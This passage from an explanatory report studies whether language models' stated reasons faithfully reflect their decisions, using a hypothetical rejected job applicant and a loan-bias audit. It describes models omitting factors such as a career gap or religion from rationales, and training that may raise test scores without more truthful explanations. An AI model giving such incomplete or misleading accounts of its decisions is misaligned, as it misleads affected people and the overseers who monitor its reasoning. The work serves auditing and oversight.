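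The researchers used chains that did not acknowledge the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, since its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely with the metadata hint.

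This explains how the filler and hint tests can both be right. The answer depended on the text, so removing the text changed it, but a reader of that text would not have learned about the hint. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern when a patient's sex affected diagnoses through reasoning that almost never mentioned it. If the applicant's gap led the model to write a harsher account of her experience, it would be wrong to say that account had no effect on the decision, but the account would still be incomplete.

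### Testing the tests

Comparing tests with each other can't show which one is right. For that, a researcher needs explanations that are known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava created some by editing models' knowledge, in the study mentioned earlier that found the tests often did no better than chance. They call their measure causal diagnosticity:

1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
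2. Edit one copy of the model to believe that she is a researcher, and another to believe that she is a lawyer. Both should now answer "no", for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to match each belief.
4. Give both explanations to a faithfulness test of the first copy. The test should give a higher score to the one that says she is a researcher.

If $F$ is the test's score, $\bar\varepsilon_i$ the faithful explanation and $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ the unfaithful one, then diagnosticity over a set $Z$ of such pairs is

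$$D = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{i \in Z} \mathbb{1}\big[F(\bar\varepsilon_i) > F(\tilde\varepsilon_i)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A graded test that ranked explanations at random would score about 0.5. The researchers used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several facts. Each test therefore has eight scores, and the table gives the lowest and highest.

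| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Added mistakes | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before the answer | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Simulatability | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Inserting random words | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No test was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, with five significant results out of eight, though its scores were never far above 0.5. The results of other tests depended heavily on the model. On the fact-checking task, the filler test scored 0.824 with Qwen and 0.280 with Gemma, so with Gemma it usually ranked the wrong explanation higher.

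### Why the yes-or-no tests scored near zero

The low scores in the last two rows come mostly from ties. A pair counts as a success only when the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure, and a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same verdict. Suppose a test ties on 90 pairs out of 100, scores the faithful explanation higher on 8, and scores the unfaithful one higher on 2. Its diagnosticity is 0.08, although it was right on 80% of the pairs where it didn't tie. With half a point for each tie, it would score 0.53. Ties also lower the chance level, because a test that tossed a coin for each explanation would tie half the time and score about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for random choices without ties.

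The inserted-word test was probably bound to produce ties, because the researchers had written both explanations in advance. Neither would mention a randomly chosen adjective, so both would pass or fail together. Simulatability has a similar problem, because both explanations support the same answer and an observer who reads either one will usually make the same prediction. So these scores are poor evidence against tests that edit a real application or ask observers about other applicants.

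On Qwen, the researchers also ran both yes-or-no and graded versions of the four tests that alter the reasoning. The yes-or-no versions, which record only whether the answer changed, scored between 0.004 and 0.278. The graded versions, which measure how far the answer's probability moved, scored between 0.432 and 0.824. Ties account for much of this gap too, but grading also preserves real information, as Siegel and colleagues had argued.

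### How good is the answer key?

The graded tests' poor results are harder to dismiss, but the experiment was artificial. In the main runs, the researchers edited each model's knowledge by putting a false fact in its prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. They checked the edits by testing whether the model assigned a higher probability to the explanation meant to be faithful. On the analogy task, it did so less than half the time. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores, 0.939 and 0.318, both come from that task, so neither deserves much weight. The researchers also tried four tests with larger versions of Qwen, up to 72 billion parameters, and found no consistent improvement.

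A larger study reached a similar conclusion using a different way to determine which chains of thought were faithful. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks whose output shows which intermediate steps the model must have computed, and used them to label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models. Most tests performed near chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best reached an AUROC of 0.70 for whole chains, where 0.5 is chance, and another reached 0.59 for individual steps. Neither worked reliably across settings.

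A third way to check the tests is to compare them with human labels. When Angdembay and colleagues did this, the step-deletion test had an AUROC of 0.349, well below chance. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a deleted step again and keep its answer, while a model that is justifying an answer it got some other way may depend more on the exact text. Predicting the labels only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, and of everything they tried, only the model judge did better.

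All three studies mainly undermine the inference from a test result to a verdict of "faithful". If a model changes its answer when its reasoning is cut, the answer did respond to the cut, but the size of the change doesn't measure how accurately the reasoning describes the decision. Input edits require a smaller inference. If removing the gap reliably changes the applicant's result and placebo edits do not, the gap affected the decision, and anyone can check whether the rationale cites it.

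### Conflicting verdicts on one applicant

Suppose the firm has full access to its model and can run every test on the line "no experience managing people". The applicant advances in 4 of 50 runs with her original résumé, and in 4 to 6 with placebo edits. All results here are invented.

| Test | Result | Verdict on the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a recruiter to rate it | 5 out of 5 | Pass |
| Remove the gap | She advances in 35 of 50 runs, and no rationale for the original cites the gap | Fail |
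| Change her name | She advances in 5 of 50 runs | Pass |
| Add management experience | She advances in 15 of 50 runs | Pass |
| Cut the reasoning before it mentions management | She advances in 24 of 50 runs | Pass |
| Have observers predict decisions on similar résumés | Accuracy rises from 70% to 79% | Pass |
| Compare her with other applicants | Three people with no gap advanced without management experience | Fail |
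| Suppress the internal activity that represents the missing experience | She advances in 14 of 50 runs | Pass |

One explanation that fits all of these results is that a long gap makes the model look harder for faults. It then finds her lack of management experience, writes about it and rejects her. Without the gap, the model usually treats missing management experience as unimportant, which would explain why three similar applicants advanced.

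The missing experience therefore did contribute to the decision. Adding it removes one fault, but in most runs the model finds another. Cutting the reasoning short helps the applicant more because the model has to decide before it has written down any fault. The observers do better with the reason because management experience has some effect on decisions about other applicants too, and because few of the résumé pairs they saw differed in gaps. The recruiter approves because the reason is sensible and true of the résumé.

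The rationale is sound but incomplete, and the factor it leaves out mattered more than the one it cites. Both failed tests point to this omission. The six passes don't contradict them, because most of those tests could not have detected it. The name swap tested a different attribute, and the repair, the cut and the internal test covered only the factor the model had cited. If the firm averaged all eight results, the score would look good despite the omission.

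Which test to believe depends on the question. The applicant wants to know why she was rejected, so the results of editing her own résumé should count most. A manager who wants to know whether reading the reasons helps staff predict the model's decisions should look at the prediction test. A vendor that wants to monitor the model's reasoning for problems needs to know whether decisions depend on that text and what the text tends to omit.

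### When models are trained to pass

A good result becomes harder to interpret once developers train a model on the test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, a study from July 2026, did this with counterfactual edits, inserting a word or a user's opinion into a question and recording whether the model's decision changed. One question describes someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report. Adding "secretly" might change the model's guess at the motive from being helpful to taking credit, and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. The training rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion that had changed its decision, or for leaving out one that had not.

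The researchers scored each model by the correlation between whether an insertion influenced it and whether it mentioned the insertion. Half the insertions in their data were influential, so a model that always or never mentioned them would score zero. After training on inserted words, Llama 3.1 8B rose from near zero to 0.536, and Qwen3 8B from near zero to 0.404. With inserted opinions, they reached 0.664 and 0.607. The study reports these same two figures, identical to three decimals, for models trained only to predict whether an opinion had changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error.

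The improvement carried over to new question sets but hardly at all to new kinds of edit. Llama trained on inserted words scored 0.178 when tested on opinions. Training Llama on opinions didn't help it with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A screening model that a vendor has trained to report inserted phrases could therefore still never mention a career gap.

Part of the gain may not come from better explanations. Before training, the researchers labelled which insertions were influential, and they did not update those labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that the model's decisions may have drifted towards the old labels. The explanations also became shorter, which reduces the risk of mentioning something irrelevant but gives the reader less context. The scoring counted any form of the inserted word, so a model could earn credit by repeating the word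 without giving it as a reason. The researchers checked for wholesale copying from the question and found no increase.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* trained models to name the most important word in a text, to black it out, or to edit the text so that the decision would change. Training on one kind of explanation tended to improve the others. When judging the mood of short messages, a 13-billion-parameter model reversed its own decision with a one-word edit 60% of the time after training, up from 30%. However, all three kinds of explanation faced the same basic check, whether changing the chosen words changed the decision. Passing it more often doesn't show that the model would do better on a different test.

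In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do well on one test and then scored them on others. Among the four tests that alter the reasoning, training on one improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. However, training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model passes the paraphrasing test by keeping its answer when the wording changes, but passes the other three by changing its answer when the reasoning is damaged.

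Training on the unlearning test improved the other scores more reliably, in 47 of 55 cases, but the gains were small. Much of the improvement came from reasoning that agreed better with the answer. Asked for a good way to improve health, one model chose a spa trip while arguing that its benefits might not count as health. After training, it argued that rest is healthy. The second argument is more coherent, but it isn't necessarily a truer account of how the model chose. Sun and colleagues say they did not set out to establish whether any of the tests is valid. Sun concludes in her thesis that such tests capture different aspects of faithfulness and should be used together.

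Some rewards don't even improve the behaviour they target. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model for depending on its reasoning and found no measurable gain in faithfulness. Disturbing the reasoning mostly measured whether the model needed some text in that position, so a model could get the reward while ignoring what the text said. Results also varied more between repeated training runs than between different rewards, so a vendor that reports one successful run may just have been lucky.

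An employer should therefore ask which tests a vendor used in training, then run a different one. If the vendor trained on inserted sentences, the employer could remove facts or change dates. The employer should also check whether the model's decisions have changed, because a vendor could improve the match between reasons and decisions by altering either one.

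## What can a test prove about one applicant?

The team lead applicant may learn that the model's stated reasons are often unfaithful. That gives her grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't settle her own case. These three claims are easy to confuse:

- The model's rationales are often unfaithful.
- Her rejection depended on a factor that her rationale does not mention.
- Her rationale is unfaithful.

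Audits and benchmarks can show that a model's stated reasons are often unfaithful, but to show anything about one applicant's rejection or the reasons given for it, somebody has to test her file.

The claim that a hidden factor influenced the decision about her also differs from the claim that the stated reason had no influence. The rationale may omit her fourteen-month gap and still be right that her lack of management experience counted. It could also be unfaithful without any hidden factor, if the outcome was close to chance and her lack of management experience made no difference.

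### From an average to a person

The overall rate of omissions in a test can be a poor estimate for one applicant. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 rejections and finds that 300 of the rationales, or 30%, omit a factor that changed the decision. Suppose also that 120 of these omissions occurred among 800 clear rejections and 180 among 200 borderline ones. The chance that an applicant's rationale omits such a factor is then 15% if hers was a clear rejection and 90% if it was borderline.

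*Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, which discusses the causes of disease, states that a population's figure applies to one person only if that person is a random draw from the population. An applicant who disputes a decision is seldom a random draw. A good average also doesn't show that the model's rationale was accurate in her case, since hers may be one of the few bad ones.

### What a loan audit shows about one borrower

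In the audit by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The p-value was 9.15 in ten million, so chance is not a credible explanation. One pair of applications, both from a Miguel Garcia, differed only in a sentence about his religion. Claude rejected one and approved the other. The stated reason for the rejection was his debts relative to his income, and the stated reason for the approval was that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

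That pair alone doesn't show that religion decided Garcia's case. Claude judged each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so the two results could have differed by chance. The audit doesn't report how many discordant pairs this test produced, but we can estimate the number from the gap and the p-value. This p-value corresponds to a McNemar statistic of about 24.1. If $b$ pairs favoured the minority religion, $c$ favoured the majority one, and there were $N$ applications, then

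$$b - c = 0.037N, \qquad b + c \approx \frac{(0.037N)^2}{24.1}$$

The religion test appears to have used fewer than the 2,500 applications given in a caption in the paper. The appendix reports a margin of error of 3.3 points, but 2,500 applications would give at most 2.8. The ethnicity test on the same model had the same 3.3-point margin with 1,490 applications, and the results table marks both tests as having stopped early. With 1,490 applications, there would be about 125 discordant pairs, 90 favouring the minority religion and 35 the majority one, compared with about 355 pairs, split 224 to 131, for 2,500 applications.

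The 35 pairs went against the overall pattern. If chance or a slight change in wording flipped those decisions, it probably flipped about 35 of the 90 as well. That leaves an excess of 55, or 61%. With 2,500 applications, the excess would be only about 41%. So for an applicant picked at random from the 90, the chance that religion made the difference is roughly three in five on the better estimate. It would be higher if the majority religion had helped some of the 35.

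Some of the rationales must have been incomplete. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the responses in discordant pairs, or about 31 of 250. Even if those 31 responses came from 31 different pairs, all among the 55 in which religion made the difference, that would leave about 24 pairs in which neither response cited religion, and the audit can't identify which pairs those are.

The audit is even less informative about a rejected borrower whose application Claude judged only once. If Claude rejected half of the applications that named a majority religion, a change of religion would need to reverse only 3.7 of every 50 rejections, or about 7%, to produce the gap.

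### Running one application many times

A firm that can rerun the model doesn't have to rely on group figures. *Unverbalized Biases in LLMs*, an online demonstration based on the loan study, runs two nearly identical applications many times and compares the acceptance rates. The firm can compare the applicant's résumé with a copy without the gap in the same way.

Suppose the model rejects her 70% of the time with the gap and 50% of the time without it. If the firm ran each version once, the model would reject her with the gap and advance her without it 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5). If the gap had no effect and the model rejected her 70% of the time in both versions, the firm would still see this result 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). The result is therefore weak evidence that the gap matters, since it is only about 1.7 times as likely with this effect as with none.

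For rejection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar{p}$, the number of runs needed for each version is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Rejected with the gap | Rejected without it | Runs of each version |
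|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 24 |
| 70% | 50% | 93 |
| 70% | 60% | 356 |
| 70% | 66.3% | About 2,490 |

The last row has a difference of 3.7 points, the same as the religion gap in the loan audit. That gap is an average, so religion might shift every applicant's chances by 3.7 points, or it might shift one applicant in ten by 37 points and have no effect on the rest. About 28 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a 37-point effect on a single applicant.

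A firm that tests many factors on one résumé needs more runs. With 20 factors, the Bonferroni correction raises the number from 93 to about 178.

### Was the gap necessary for the rejection?

When one version is rejected in 70% of runs and the other in 50%, 20 of every 70 rejections of the first version, or 29%, are excess. With only 93 runs of each version, this share is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 44%.

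It is tempting to read the 29% as the chance that the gap caused her rejection. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls that chance the probability of necessity:

$$\text{PN} = P(\text{she advances without the gap} \mid \text{she has the gap and is rejected})$$

Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that the two rejection rates are not enough to calculate it. Suppose the model judges her on 100 occasions, each with one outcome for the résumé with the gap and one for the résumé without it. We know from the rates that 70 of the outcomes with the gap and 50 of those without it are rejections, but we don't know which outcomes belong to the same occasion.

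| How the outcomes pair up | Rejected either way | Rejected only with the gap | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the gap never hurts her | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| The outcomes are independent | 35 | 35 | 50% |
| The rejections overlap as little as possible | 20 | 50 | 71% |

The probability therefore lies between 29% and 71%. These bounds assume that nothing influences both which version the model receives and what it decides. The firm guarantees this by choosing the versions itself, but the edit must also change only the gap. The probability is exactly 29% only if we also assume monotonicity, which here means that removing the gap could never turn an advance into a rejection.

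Monotonicity is a poor fit for a model that picks its words partly at random. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) analyse systems whose outcomes stay random even when every cause is fixed. In such a system, monotonicity requires that rejection be either certain with the gap or impossible without it, and here it is neither. Watson and Beckers keep the actual rejection fixed and treat the outcome without the gap as a fresh random draw. If the firm has fixed everything except the random choice of tokens, the probability of necessity is her chance of advancing without the gap, which is 50%, and the 29% is only a minimum.

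A starting number called the seed determines a computer's random numbers, so the firm could run both versions with the same seed and compare the results. But once the two texts differ, the same random numbers can select different words, so this would just be another pair of runs and would not show what would have happened with the same luck.

The 50% also includes some chance variation unrelated to the gap. If the gap had no effect and the model rejected her 70% of the time either way, the same calculation would still give 30%, because a fresh run would advance her 30% of the time. Watson and Beckers describe a similar problem in medicine, where some patients would do worse under a treatment purely by chance, and suggest using an ineffective treatment as a reference point. The firm can avoid this problem by reporting the two rejection rates. "The model rejects you 70% of the time with the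 gap and 50% without it" is easier to understand than any probability of causation and requires fewer assumptions.

It is easier to tell whether the rationale is complete. A rationale that leaves out a 20-point effect is incomplete, even if the gap probably did not decide the outcome.

### When more likely than not is the standard

Courts face the same problem when they decide whether an exposure caused one person's illness. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required the exposure to more than double the risk. The reason is that the minimum probability of necessity is $1 - 1/\text{RR}$, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. An RR above 2 puts this minimum above 50%.

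The applicant's ratio is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, so these rates alone can't show whether the gap was more likely than not necessary for her rejection. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean court decision about smoking, explains that a ratio below 2 leaves the question open because the formula gives only a minimum for that probability.

When the effect is larger, the choice of assumptions can make little difference. In an earlier example, the applicant advanced in 4 of 50 runs with the gap and 35 of 50 without it. The rejection rates are 92% and 30%, a ratio of about 3.1, and the probability of necessity lies between 67% and 76%.

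A group's ratio can also be badly wrong about one of its members. Tian and Pearl invent a Mr A, who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the excess share was only 12.5%. But among people who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users died and 28 of 1,000 non-users. Half of this second group were non-users, so their deaths came to 14 per 1,000 of the whole group. That equals the trial's death rate without the drug, which is the rate to expect if nobody took it. Everyone who would have died without the drug must therefore have avoided it, so the drug must have killed Mr A. A firm avoids this mistake when it reruns the applicant's own résumé, because the rates then describe her and not a group.

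None of these figures includes rejections where the gap was enough by itself but another defect would have led to rejection anyway. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* makes a related distinction for disease. A comparison at the end of a study misses the effect on people who fell ill sooner because of an exposure but would have fallen ill by then anyway.

### When the output is fixed

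If the model always gives the same output for the same text, one run of each version is enough to establish that the model rejects her with one version and advances her with the other, so the firm doesn't need 93 runs. A few repeats are still worthwhile on a vendor's servers, because rounding can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied.

But a placebo edit might reverse the decision too. When outputs are fixed, the firm should test different edits instead of repeating the same one. If none of 40 varied placebo edits reverses the rejection, the firm can be 95% confident that no more than about 7% of such edits would. It should also remove the gap in several ways, such as by extending the previous job or listing only years instead of months. If nearly all of these versions advance and none of the placebos do, the gap is a much better explanation than the wording.

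An experiment in the appendix to the loan study shows how much the wording of an edit can matter. Arcuschin and colleagues fixed the outputs of Gemma 3 12B and wrote three sets of edits for each of nine factors in about 1,336 job applications. For one way of signalling gender, the model favoured women by 2.0 points under two of the sets but by only 0.2 under the third. That 1.8-point difference means the wording changed at least 24 individual decisions. For each of the nine factors, all three sets gave an effect in the same direction, so the group result was fairly stable even though some individual results were not.

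Making the output deterministic doesn't help if the firm's product normally samples its answers. At temperature zero, the model might reject the applicant every time, even though she had a 40% chance of advancing in actual use. The firm should test her application with the same settings the model had when it rejected her.

### Borrowing evidence from other applicants

When there are few runs per applicant, a statistical model can combine them with results from other applicants, as Matton and colleagues did for their questions. The combined estimate is usually more accurate across the group, but it may be less accurate for an unusual applicant.

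Suppose 93 runs of each version suggest that the gap raised the applicant's chance of rejection by 20 points, with a standard error $s$ of 7 points. Among other applicants, the effects of a gap vary around zero with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 5 points. A simple pooled estimate is

$$20 \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2} = 20 \times \frac{25}{25 + 49} \approx 6.8 \text{ points}$$

If the effects on other applicants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate for her would be about 17.8, even though her own results are the same in both calculations.

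Pooling her result with other applicants' is reasonable if the firm has 500 complaints and wants to decide which to investigate first, because extreme results from a few runs are often partly luck. But if the applicant learns that the effect in her case was "only 6.8 points", she can fairly object that most of the reduction from 20 comes from other people's files. The firm can answer her by running her résumé more often. If 1,000 runs of each version still show a 20-point difference, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points and the pooled estimate rises to about 17, even if the effects on other applicants are small. The firm therefore has less need to rely on other people's data than a doctor, who can't observe the same illness in one patient 1,000 times.

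### What to save when the decision is made

These tests work only if the firm can recreate the conditions of the original decision. For each applicant, it should save:

- the application exactly as the model received it, after any software had shortened or reformatted it
- the full prompt, including the job advert, the instructions and anything the product added
- the exact versions of the model and the product
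- the settings, including the temperature, the seed, the reasoning effort and the limit on length
- the complete output, with the decision, the rationale and any summary of the reasoning in their original order
- the other candidates the model saw, their order, and the rule or cut-off that turned its output into a decision

Leaving a small detail off this list can make a rerun misleading. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, report a temperature of 0.7, a seed of 42, a limit of 6,000 tokens and a top-p of 0.95. With that top-p, the software chose only among the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. A tester who left top-p at 1 would let in unlikely tokens and might get different rejection rates.

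If the firm interviews only the top five candidates, it has to rerun the model on the whole pool, with the applicant's edited résumé in its original position. Running her résumé alone would show whether her score changed, but not whether she would have made the shortlist. If the firm deletes the other applications, it can no longer test that.

The firm also needs to check whether the system has changed since the decision. If the model rejected the applicant in March but advances her in 49 of 50 reruns in June, either the rejection was a rare result or something has changed. To check, the firm could keep a fixed set of test applications, record how often each one advances, and run the set again before investigating a complaint. If those rates have changed, the applicant's reruns show how the current system treats her but are weak evidence about why she was rejected in March.

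A dispute is about the rationale the applicant received, so the firm must save that too. New runs produce new rationales, and some may mention the gap. That would show that the model can cite the gap, but it wouldn't make the original rationale more complete.

### What a firm can conclude about one person

The table assumes that the firm has the original prompt and settings, and that its edits change only what they are meant to change.

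| Test | If the result counts against the rationale | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a reader to rate the reason | It may be wrong or irrelevant to the job, so the firm should recheck the file. It could still be faithful. | The reason is convincing. Its faithfulness remains unknown. |
| Audit many pairs of applications | Some applicants' rationales are incomplete, and hers needs its own test. | A large average effect is unlikely, but the factor could still have affected her. |
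| Remove an unmentioned factor and run each version once, with sampling | The factor is worth testing with more runs. | The factor may still have an effect that one run missed. |
| Remove an unmentioned factor and run each version many times, with placebo edits | The factor affected her chances, and a rationale that omits it is incomplete. | Any effect by itself was probably too small for the test to detect. Another defect may have hidden its influence. |
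| Remove an unmentioned factor when outputs are fixed | That edit reverses her result. If placebo edits rarely do, the factor is the likely reason. | That edit was not enough to reverse her result, but the factor may still have counted against her. |
| Repair the stated defect | The repair doesn't help her. The reason is unsound unless another defect was enough to reject her anyway. | The stated defect counted against her. Other factors may have counted too. |
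| Cut short or corrupt the reasoning | The model rejects her without that text. The text may still name the right factor. | Her rejection depended on the text, unless the edit merely confused the model. The text may still omit something. |
| Predict decisions about similar applicants | Her reason is a poor guide to those decisions, though it may be true of hers. | Her reason is a useful guide, but it may name a factor that merely tends to accompany the real one. |
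| Compare her with other applicants | Someone with the same defect advanced, so the firm should rerun both files. | The decisions fit her stated reason, but may fit other reasons equally well. |
| Suppress the cited factor inside the model | The factor probably didn't contribute, if the researchers identified the right internal activity. | The cited factor contributed. The test can't show whether the rationale omits others. |
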